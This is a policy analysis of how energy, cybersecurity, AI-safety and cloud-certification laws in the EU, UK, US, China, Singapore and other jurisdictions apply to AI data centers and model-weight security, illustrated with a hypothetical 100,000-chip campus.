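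Germany already has binding limits under its Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, which applies to data centers of 300 kilowatts or more. As passed, the Act requires data centers that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years, and older ones to reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. If the example campus were new, it would be exactly at the 1.2 limit, so one hot summer could push it over. New sites must also reuse 10% of their energy as heat, or 20% if they open from July 2028, with exceptions where no suitable user is nearby. For the campus, 20% would be 36 megawatts of heat, enough for a large district heating network.

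The German act also requires operators of sites with at least 1 megawatt to have a certified energy or environmental management system, so an independent certifier examines how they measure and reduce consumption. The maximum fine is only €100,000, which the example campus spends on electricity in less than six hours at €100 per megawatt-hour. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to cut the act back to what EU law requires.

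Australia's energy rating for data centers has a stronger check. Under NABERS, a government-run scheme, an accredited assessor examines a data center's energy data before it receives a star rating, which lasts a year. The rating is generally voluntary, but the federal government requires five stars out of six from data centers on its main supplier panel.

No US federal law requires data centers as a class to publish figures like those in the EU database. States have tried to collect some of them. A Texas agency surveyed data center companies about their water use, but fewer than a third responded (Martinez 2026, *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*). The EU's experience suggests that a legal duty to report may not work much better if nobody pursues companies that ignore it.

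### NIS2 and the in-house exception

Cybersecurity laws give officials more power than energy laws do. The EU's main cybersecurity law is NIS2, a 2022 directive that each member state must write into its own law. It covers medium-sized and large companies that provide data center or cloud services. These companies must manage risks to their systems and buildings, including risks from suppliers, and their directors must approve and oversee the security measures.

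The largest providers count as "essential entities". National authorities can inspect their sites, carry out random checks, scan their systems for weaknesses and demand evidence. An authority can also order a security audit by an independent body, and the company normally pays for it. In a SOC 2 audit, the company also pays, but it chooses the auditor and the scope. For medium-sized providers, the authority generally needs some sign of a violation before it intervenes.

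Suppose the operator of the example campus discovers at noon on Monday that an intruder has copied a checkpoint. If the theft counts as a significant incident, the operator must send the authority an early warning by noon on Tuesday, a fuller notification by noon on Thursday, and a final report a month after that. For data center providers, EU rules define "significant" to include an outage of any length, reduced availability for more than an hour, a suspected malicious breach of data, and compromised physical access to the site.

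A company that breaks the rules faces a fine. National law must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As a last resort, the authority can seek to temporarily ban the chief executive from managing the company.

Because of a gap in NIS2, whether it covers an AI data center could depend on who owns the site, even if the chips and model weights are the same. According to the preamble, "data center service" does not include an in-house data center that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. NIS2 applies if the operator of the campus rents it to a developer. If the developer owns the campus and only trains its own models there, the site may fall outside NIS2, unless the developer is covered for another reason, such as selling cloud services.

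The EU country where a data center company has its main establishment supervises it, even if the data center is in another country. An Irish authority might therefore be responsible for a campus in Spain and would need Spanish help to inspect it.

Many EU member states missed the October 17, 2024 deadline for writing the NIS2 directive into national law. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so. Germany's version took effect in December 2025.

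### DORA and data centers that serve banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, protects the financial system from failures of the technology companies it depends on. European financial regulators can designate a provider as critical and supervise it directly. They named the first 19 critical providers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Equinix and Digital Realty, which mainly rent out data center space.

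The supervisors may enter these providers' business premises, examine records and interview staff. They can inspect sites outside the EU too, but only if the provider consents and the host country does not object. After an inspection they issue recommendations. A provider may decline to follow them but must explain why, and regulators can ultimately order banks to stop using that provider.

If a provider refuses to cooperate with an investigation, supervisors can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. For a company with €5 billion in annual turnover, the limit is about €137,000 a day, or about €25 million over six months. The maximum fine under NIS2 for the same company would be at least €100 million.

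The duty to report incidents falls on the bank, which must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Its contracts for critical services must also give the bank and its regulators the right to inspect the provider. Financial regulators could therefore inspect an AI campus with one bank among its tenants, but would not inspect an identical campus that only trained models.

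### The UK's bill

The UK government named data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave operators more government support in a crisis but imposed no security duties on them. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would impose such duties.

As introduced, the bill covers data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. The second threshold closes most of the gap that NIS2 leaves. A developer that owned the example campus and used all of it would still be covered, because the campus has 15 times the threshold capacity.

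Under the bill, operators would have to send a first report of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours, and tell the customers likely to be affected. Inspectors could enter business premises. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the security duties would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many of the duties depend on secondary legislation, so operators will have time to prepare even after Parliament passes the bill.

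### China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme

China's cybersecurity rules have the broadest coverage. Its Multi-Level Protection Scheme, which is based on the 2017 Cybersecurity Law, applies to every network operator, including those without outside customers. The operator assigns each system to one of five levels, according to how much harm its failure could do to citizens, public order or national security. The operator must register systems at Level 2 or above with the police, and a licensed assessor must test Level 3 systems every year.

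The standards for each level cover physical access, networks, computers and management, and are more specific than ISO/IEC 27001. The assessor scores the system using a checklist. The operator hires and pays the assessor, as in other commercial audits, but must file the results with the police.

Rules from 2018 also let police do their own inspections of companies that provide data center services. Police can enter machine rooms, examine and copy records, and test systems remotely, all without the operator's consent.

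Under measures that took effect in November 2025, an ordinary operator must report a relatively serious incident within four hours, and an operator of critical infrastructure must report it within one hour. In the example of the stolen checkpoint, the first report might be due at 4 p.m. on Monday, 20 hours before the one in the EU. Such a short deadline gets officials involved early, but the operator will often know little more by then than that something has gone wrong.

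Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the maximum fine for security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). That is a small sum for a large company, but authorities can also suspend its business or revoke its license.

### Singapore

Singapore's Parliament amended the Cybersecurity Act in May 2024 to cover "foundational digital infrastructure", which means cloud services and data center facilities. The government has been bringing the amendments into force in stages since October 2025. Only providers that the Commissioner of Cybersecurity designates as major have duties under this part of the Act, so a site's size alone does not determine whether the law applies.

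A designated provider must follow codes of practice and report incidents that disrupt its service in Singapore by a deadline set in regulations. Officers investigating a serious incident can enter premises after giving reasonable notice. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to S$200,000 or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

| Law | Which data centers? | Can officials enter? | First incident report | Maximum fine | Status |
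|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Medium and large providers of data center or cloud services | Yes, with random checks for essential entities | 24 hours | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover | In force through national laws |
| DORA (EU) | Providers designated as critical to finance | Yes | The bank reports, within 4 hours of classifying the incident | 1% of average daily turnover per day, for up to six months | In force since January 2025 |
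| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | 1 MW or more, or 10 MW if only the owner uses it | Yes | 24 hours | £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Introduced November 2025 |
| Multi-Level Protection Scheme (China) | All | Yes, the police | 1 to 4 hours | 10 million yuan | In force, with higher fines since January 2026 |
| Cybersecurity Act (Singapore) | Designated major providers | Yes, after a serious incident | Set by regulations | S$200,000 or 10% of turnover in Singapore | Amended 2024, in force in stages |

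None of these laws mentions model weights. An inspector under any of them could ask how the campus protects its weights, since they are valuable data, but would have no specific standard to judge the answer against. The laws also focus on keeping services running. Stealing weights does not interrupt service, so a regulator concerned mainly with outages may pay little attention to such theft.

### Inspections and penalties so far

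Few penalties against data center operators have become public. In 2017, in one of the first cases under China's Cybersecurity Law, police warned a Chongqing company that provided data center services and had not kept its users' login records. They gave the company 15 days to correct the fault but did not fine it.

In October 2023, the cooling failed at an Equinix data center in Singapore during work on the chilled water system, and about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions at two of its tenants, the banks DBS and Citibank, could not go through. The Monetary Authority of Singapore barred DBS from making non-essential changes to its technology for six months, partly because of earlier outages. The regulator had authority over the bank but not over the data center, a gap that the new provisions are meant to narrow.

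The small number of known cases does not prove that the laws are weak, because most inspections are confidential, several of the laws are new, and an operator that expects a visit may fix its problems beforehand. But the maximum fines show only what regulators could do. Better evidence of enforcement would be how often they enter server halls and whether they have staff who understand a cluster of 100,000 chips.

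### What the US has instead

No general US law sets cybersecurity requirements for private data centers or lets officials inspect them. The rules an operator faces depend on its customers and investors. A cloud provider that serves federal agencies needs FedRAMP certification, and a company listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A private company with no government contracts may have neither duty.

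Congress passed a broader reporting law in 2022. It would require companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report substantial incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These duties don't take effect until CISA issues a final rule. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline and set a new target of May 2026.

The US recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water and information technology. AI has no sector of its own, and data centers mostly fall under information technology or communications. Supporters of a separate AI sector argue that it would make one agency clearly responsible for AI companies and the sites they depend on, and would help the companies share warnings about attacks. Opponents say that the existing sectors already cover most of these companies, and that another one would add meetings and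 paperwork without closing a particular gap.

Designation may change less than either side expects. It assigns a federal agency to work with an industry, but the cooperation is largely voluntary. The UK made a similar designation for data centers in 2024, but the government still needed a bill to create security duties and allow inspections. If the US designated AI as a sector, Congress would still have to pass a law before anyone could inspect the example campus in Texas.

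## Do AI safety laws reach the data center?

AI safety laws deal with model weights more directly than cybersecurity laws do, but place almost all their duties on the developer. At the site in New Mexico where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, most of these laws would make OpenAI responsible for protecting weights stored on Oracle's machines. Oracle would be involved only as far as its contract with OpenAI required.

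### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The example campus could perform another 1.2×10^26 FLOP in those two weeks, but a developer that plans a large run knows its size in advance, so it must give notice earlier.

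Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model", which includes the server hall even if another company runs it. A developer that rents its chips would have to pass this duty on to the operator by contract, and might rely on the operator's SOC 2 report as evidence.

The Act does not define "adequate". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. An early draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum level of security. The final code instead requires each developer to name the attackers it is defending against, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders.

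The code's security appendix is more concrete. Developers should keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and encrypt the weights in storage and in transit. They should limit data center access to people who need it, and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorized people or devices. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same goals. An auditor at the example campus could compare the register with the contents of the storage servers, although a copy on an unlisted machine would be hard to find.

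Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through its API or source code, and it can use outside experts. The Act's provisions on evaluating these models do not mention entering a data center. National authorities can enter many data centers under NIS2, so the Commission and a national authority would have to work together to check a server hall. If the developer owned the site and NIS2 did not apply, perhaps neither could enter.

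The Commission also depends on developers for the compute figures that trigger the Act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. The Act does require developers to document training time and energy use, which allows a rough check. At 40% utilization, a training run of 10^26 FLOP on the example campus would use about 50 gigawatt-hours, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 5. A developer that understated its compute would also have to understate its energy use, which the operator's electricity bills could expose.

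### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers of these models must publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer, by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company with weak protection could comply by describing it accurately.

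The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but nobody has to routinely inspect the company's security. SB 53 protects the developer's safety staff if they report serious dangers. A technician who works for a separate data center operator would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but stealing weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If an intruder quietly copied a finished model from the example campus, the developer might never have to report it to the state.

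New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a similar clause on securing weights. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and follows the same general model. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits cover the developer, so an auditor who wanted to test the locks on a server hall the developer rents would probably need the operator's permission.

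California came close to regulating operators directly. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to anyone running a cluster with a peak of at least 10^20 FLOP per second and fast internal networking. Before renting out enough capacity to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer and assess its plans. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's machines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law. This may help explain why California's later law left out the duties for operators.

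### Executive Order 14110

The federal government briefly required companies to report their large computing clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Developers of the largest models had to describe their training plans and the physical and digital security of their model weights. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

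The order set an interim threshold for clusters until Commerce could write its own. It covered machines in a single data center, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. For the chips in the example campus, the threshold works out as:

10^20 ÷ (2.5×10^15) = 40,000 chips

With 100,000 chips and a theoretical peak of 2.5×10^20 operations per second, the campus would have been well above the threshold. Using theoretical peak was sensible, because an operator can calculate it from the number and model of the chips without knowing what its tenants are doing. But a company could have stayed below the threshold by splitting 100,000 chips evenly among three separate data centers, even if it then connected them to train one model.

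In September 2024, the Commerce Department's BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order that required reporting on January 20, 2025, which ended the duty to report. Ansari argues that the order showed that such reporting is practical, but acknowledges that nobody tested its accuracy against companies trying to cheat. Because the order lasted less than 15 months, it is better evidence that a government can write a workable definition of a cluster than that it can keep a complete register of clusters.

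In January 2024 BIS made a related proposal that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including the people who ultimately owned them, and to make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. A US developer renting the whole example campus would not have triggered either duty.

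BIS had not finalized this proposal either when Trump took office. The revocation left in place the legal basis for the proposal's identity checks, a separate 2021 order from his first term. BIS has since used its export rules to require customer checks at some foreign data centers.

Ansari describes a version that would monitor customers' computing use as well as their identities. Providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. On the example chips at 40% utilization, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 27.8 million chip-hours to reach, so a warning at half the threshold would come at about 13.9 million. A customer that divided the work equally among three providers would use about 9.3 million at each and trigger no warning, unless the providers shared their totals.

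### The bills before Congress

Three bills to regulate frontier AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who would check the models and when.

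The most detailed text is the version of the FRONTIER Act that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, which went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, who co-led the bill, has since released a revised version without him. The July bill would have overridden state laws on auditing and incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version would keep stronger state laws in place.

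The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose duties on companies that have trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations, but not on companies that only supply the chips. Developers with at least $1 billion in recent AI spending and over $50 million in revenue would have to publish a framework that includes cybersecurity for nonpublic weights, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. Any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights would have to be reported within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt, which would close the gap in SB 53.

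The auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. This could include a training run's job schedules or the list of people who can download a checkpoint. The developer could forbid copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. But the duty to grant access falls on the developer, so in New Mexico the auditor could demand OpenAI's records and would have no equivalent right to Oracle's.

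Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department. The annual auditor would mostly check whether the developer kept its own promises, much as a SOC 2 auditor does, while the IVO would judge whether the safeguards were good enough. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and describe any limits the developer had placed on the IVO's access.

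The developer would hire the IVO, which creates the same conflict of interest as in commercial audits. The bill tries to counter this by revoking the IVO's license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. The IVO would keep its license only if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many.

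Each large developer would also have to register with Commerce and list its principal place of business and every US office, but not its data centers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials would have to find out from the developer or another source where it was being trained. A Senate bill from the Congress that ended in January 2025 defined a "covered data center", a term that the July FRONTIER Act lacks.

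Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, the act relies on independent verifiers. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Because approval comes before release, the training run may be over by the time a regulator decides. That is too late to prevent the theft of a checkpoint during training, or to stop a company from training a model it intends to use only internally.

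The SAFE AI Act comes closest to putting officials at the sites where AI is trained. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November and the draft text on December 2, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

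The bill would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. It would also let CAISI, the AI center at NIST, require a company to set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models" and stay within them. Computing power is one of the main inputs. An evaluator enforcing a limit on it would need to know how many chips the company was using and for how long, including any it rented.

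An official placed inside the company could still be far from the data center, because engineers usually direct training from an office that may be hundreds of miles from the chips. In that office, the official could learn what a run was for and how large it was meant to be, which would be difficult to discover in the server hall. But the official would have to visit the site to count the chips or check the locks. Hashim and colleagues mainly criticize the bill's delay, because most of its measures would begin only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not start until mid-2028.

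| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who has duties? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers | European Commission |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Developers | Attorney general, after a suspected violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | Developers | State regulator and attorney general |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect January 2027 | Developers | Independent auditors from 2028 |
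| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed 2024 | Developers and cluster operators | Independent auditors and attorney general |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Developers and cluster owners | Commerce Department, using companies' reports |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Since revised | Developers | Independent auditors and licensed verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Developers | Independent verifiers and a federal regulator |
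| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers | Government evaluators inside companies |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have already given outsiders access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Unlike a bank examiner, METR has no legal power to demand anything if Anthropic changes its mind.

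OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. An assessor that found an unpatched vulnerability in a cluster's management network would have good reason to accept a delay, since publishing immediately would help attackers. But OpenAI could also ask for a delay because a finding is embarrassing.

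This access goes beyond what METR had before. When METR reviewed a 2025 risk report by Anthropic, its nonpublic evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic therefore controlled most of what METR saw. Someone with an employee's access can look for things the company did not think to provide or would prefer to withhold. METR's position has also changed since it wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not intended to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

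Outsiders with this much access also create a security risk. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models and, in a later incident, probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An intelligence service that could not get into Anthropic might try METR, so a serious audit of who can reach the weights would have to include the evaluators' accounts and laptops.

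Voluntary access also depends on the companies' continued consent. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

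It is unclear whether the evaluators at either company can see data center records. Employee-level access might include job schedules and compute budgets, which many engineers need for their work. METR could use these to check the size of a training run. Chip inventories, maintenance logs and door records usually belong to the data center's operator. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, so a METR evaluator with the same access as an Anthropic engineer would still need the cloud company's permission to enter a server hall.

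## Why do the rules differ from one jurisdiction to another?

Whether any outsider can enter a server hall also depends on the country. Suppose a local company owns the example campus and rents all of it to one large AI developer, which trains models there and sells them worldwide. The table shows the main rules that would apply in five places.

| Location | What must the operator report? | Who may inspect? | Does anyone ask what the chips compute? |
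|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Backup generator use to the state, plus investment and jobs if it claims the state's tax exemption | State environmental officials, and local building and fire inspectors | No. State AI laws elsewhere in the US put safety duties on the developer |
| Germany | Energy and water figures every year, and serious security incidents within 24 hours | The federal cybersecurity agency | The developer must notify the European Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP |
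| Malaysia | Exports of US AI chips, and security incidents within six hours if the government designates the operator as critical | Malaysian officials at designated sites, and US officials if the operator agrees | Not directly, but US export rules ask who rents the chips |
| Australia | Energy use every year, and serious security incidents within 12 hours if the site handles important data for government or critical infrastructure | Energy regulators, with consent or a warrant | Not directly, but US export rules ask who rents the chips |
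| China | Energy use, security test results, and serious incidents within one to four hours | Police, without the operator's consent | Regulators can question the developer of a public AI service about its training data and algorithms |

The US export rule on Chinese customers would apply in Germany too. In all five places, nobody routinely compares the developer's account of a training run with records from the machines.

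### Different aims and different units

The rules differ partly because the laws have different aims. Germany's energy law is meant to save electricity, China's protection scheme to resist attacks, and US export law to keep chips from rivals. The EU AI Act is meant partly to limit dangerous models. An energy official therefore has good reason to ask about cooling, and an export official to ask about customers.

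But laws with the same aim also differ, so aims explain what a law is about much better than they explain its details. For example, all the incident reports in the table are meant to help governments respond to attacks, yet their deadlines range from one to 24 hours.

The laws also measure size in different units. Each chip on the example campus accounts for 1.5 kilowatts of power for computing, or 1.8 kilowatts including cooling and other overhead. These figures can be used to convert the thresholds into numbers of chips.

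| Rule | Threshold | Example chips needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| US export rule on Chinese customers | 12 million TPP | 300 |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | About 330 |
| UK security bill | 1 megawatt, or 10 if only the owner uses the site | About 670, or 6,700 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,160 for 100 days at 40% utilization |
| Australian energy reporting | 100 terajoules a year at one facility | About 1,760 at full load |
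| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | About 11,600 for 100 days at 40% utilization |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Peak of 10^20 FLOP per second | 40,000 |

The EU would require a site with 1,000 of these chips to report its energy use, but Australia would not. The site's tenant could train a model for 100 days without crossing the AI Act's threshold.

More efficient chips also let a site do more computing before it reaches an energy threshold, but they don't change the FLOP thresholds. If a new chip did the same work on half the electricity, a site could do twice as much computing before it reached the EU's 500 kilowatts. Kilowatts are the right unit for planning a power grid, but an energy register becomes a less reliable guide to computing power as chips improve.

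The extra duties for large developers under SB 53 also depend on revenue, which has no fixed relationship to chips. A startup could spend billions of investors' dollars on a training run before its annual revenue passed the $500 million threshold. Revenue is a sensible measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a poor measure of its model's capabilities.

Two counts may not match even if both use kilowatts, because their thresholds can differ. *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026) reports that Germany's new public register lists 319 data centers by name and 166 anonymously, out of an estimated 2,000. That is 24%, but the share that complied must be higher, because the estimate includes sites with connections above 100 kilowatts, while the German energy law applies only from 300. Calculating the true share would require a count of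 the sites above 300.

### Whom the law can reach, and what counts as proof

Governments tend to regulate the companies they have power over. The US can set conditions on the sale of American chips, so its export rules apply to suppliers. Malaysia has no comparable control over chip makers, but it has authority over the operators on its territory. The EU can regulate foreign developers because they want to sell their models in Europe.

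This does not explain why the US does not regulate its own operators. American policymakers knew how to write such rules, since California's SB 1047 and Executive Order 14110 both included duties for companies with large clusters. The obstacle in both cases was political. California's governor vetoed the bill, and a new president revoked the order.

Jurisdictions also differ in the kinds of proof they require. Self-reporting costs everyone little, an auditor paid by the company costs the government little, and state inspection requires trained staff. China could assign inspections to a large existing police force. A country without such a force would have to recruit people who understand both law and computer clusters.

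But cost cannot be the only reason, because one country may use different kinds of proof for the same subject. Germany requires an independent certifier to examine a large data center's energy management, while the EU's energy label relies on figures that nobody has to check.

### Secrecy and competition for investment

Operators argue that detailed figures would reveal trade secrets, and the Commission has largely accepted this for its energy database. Germany's register, however, includes figures for 319 named data centers, so publication is possible at many sites. The operators with the most to hide may run some of the 166 anonymous sites or the sites that did not report at all.

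Governments also want the investment. According to Burtscher, Germany plans to raise its data center capacity from about 2 gigawatts to more than 4 by 2030. Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026) reported that the cabinet agreed in June to give data centers more time to meet efficiency rules and switch to renewable energy. Oder's *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* (2026) describes how environmental groups and industry clashed over the bill, which would cut the German law back toward EU requirements. Burtscher expected parliament to pass it in November.

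Burtscher, who opposes the bill, points out that just over a third of the German sites already meet future PUE limits. Another third of the sites that reported individually had a PUE above 1.5. The sites that already meet the limits are good evidence that the limits are achievable, but weaker evidence that most operators could meet them cheaply, since efficient sites have less reason to avoid the register.

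Bitkom (2026), the German technology industry association, asked for practical requirements that are the same across Europe, not simply for weaker rules. A company with sites in several countries may prefer one fairly strict rule to many different ones.

Competition for investment does not always lead to looser rules. The UK wants more data centers but is adding security duties, and Illinois has passed a law requiring audits of large AI developers.

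### Rules that exist only on paper

Some differences are accidents of timing. Between January 15 and January 20, 2025, the US had a reporting requirement for large computing clusters and a detailed security standard for data centers seeking special export status. On paper, its rules for AI computing were among the most specific in the world. Within four months, a new administration had revoked the reporting requirement and stopped enforcing the security standard.

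Delays have also made rules differ within the EU. Many member states were late in writing the NIS2 directive into national law, so an operator with identical data centers in two EU countries could face enforceable duties in only one of them.

Comparing statutes can therefore exaggerate how much governments disagree, and it can also hide differences in enforcement. A German inspector and a Chinese police officer may both have the right to enter the campus, but the effect on the operator depends on how often they use it.

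### Why ISO/IEC 27001 certificates travel

A customer in Australia can usually rely on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from a German certifier. The national bodies that accredit certifiers evaluate one another and agree to treat certificates from each other's certifiers as equivalent. Certifiers in both countries work from the same standard, so they should be looking for the same things.

The agreement is easy to maintain partly because it requires little of governments. The standard lets each organization choose safeguards to suit its own risks, and it has no rule about who owns the company or which country's courts can demand its data. A government that accepts the certificate keeps all its powers, including the power to send an inspector or refuse to buy the service.

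### How the EU's cloud scheme stalled

The EU tried to create a common certificate with more specific requirements. In December 2020 its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published a draft of the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). *Technical is political* (Bômont, 2025) explains how this technical project turned into a dispute over American companies.

The first draft had three levels of assurance and required providers to disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied. The Commission then asked ENISA to also require providers at the highest level to keep and process data only in the EU, have their headquarters in Europe and be majority-owned by Europeans.

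The ownership rule was a response to US law, which can require an American company to hand over data even if the servers are in Europe. Better locks or network encryption would not remove that legal duty, so supporters saw ownership as a security matter. Opponents called the rule a political test that would exclude the best providers.

Certification was voluntary, but NIS2 allows governments to require certified services in critical sectors. Governments could therefore prevent providers without the highest level of certification from selling to hospitals, power companies and public agencies. American providers had about two-thirds of the European cloud infrastructure market in 2024, and European providers had 15%.

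Seven countries, including the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, objected to the condition in July 2022. France, Italy, Spain and Germany supported it. ENISA included it in a May 2023 draft, which twelve countries opposed. A March 2024 version left the matter to national regulators. European companies then complained that this would divide the market again. They also feared "certification shopping", in which a provider applies in the country with the most lenient certifier.

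Bômont attributes the split partly to business interests and partly to different fears. The Netherlands and Poland had agreements with large US cloud companies, while French firms had spent heavily on meeting a national standard that already contained an ownership rule. Baltic and eastern European governments worried more about Russian cyberattacks than American surveillance, and American products offered them strong protection immediately.

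National practice only partly fits this division. Cullen International's *Only a few national cloud schemes include sovereignty and data residency requirements* (2026) compared 19 EU countries and found such requirements in five: the Czech Republic, France, Italy, Poland and Slovakia. Poland has a requirement even though it had opposed the EU condition, but that requirement may concern only where data is kept. Germany had supported the condition but was not among the five.

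### SecNumCloud and C5

France's national cybersecurity agency uses a standard called SecNumCloud to approve cloud services for sensitive work. *Trusted Cloud* (Szczepanski, 2026) calls it the cornerstone of France's policy on trusted cloud services. To be approved, a company must meet rules on ownership and foreign control as well as technical ones.

Germany's C5, from its federal cybersecurity agency, works more like SOC 2. An independent auditor examines the provider's controls, either on one date or over a period. The provider must disclose where it operates and which laws apply to it, but it does not have to be European. Much of the evidence can be used for both a C5 and a SOC 2 report.

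If an American company owned the example campus and ran it as a cloud service near Paris, it could seek a C5 report but would fail SecNumCloud's ownership rules. If a French company bought the site, that obstacle might disappear even if the site's physical security stayed the same. American providers have responded with "sovereign" European versions of their services, which Bômont considers a technical improvement that cannot fully remove the risk of foreign interference.

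Both national schemes continued because the EU never adopted a replacement. Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cybersecurity certification scheme remains uncertain* notes that national schemes should normally disappear once EUCS takes effect. After the draft dropped the ownership condition, France fought to keep SecNumCloud, because a weaker European scheme would have been worse for France than no European scheme.

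### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would change

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a different approach. The *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would put sovereignty requirements in a separate law and leave technical security to EUCS, and work on EUCS would resume. The act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies.

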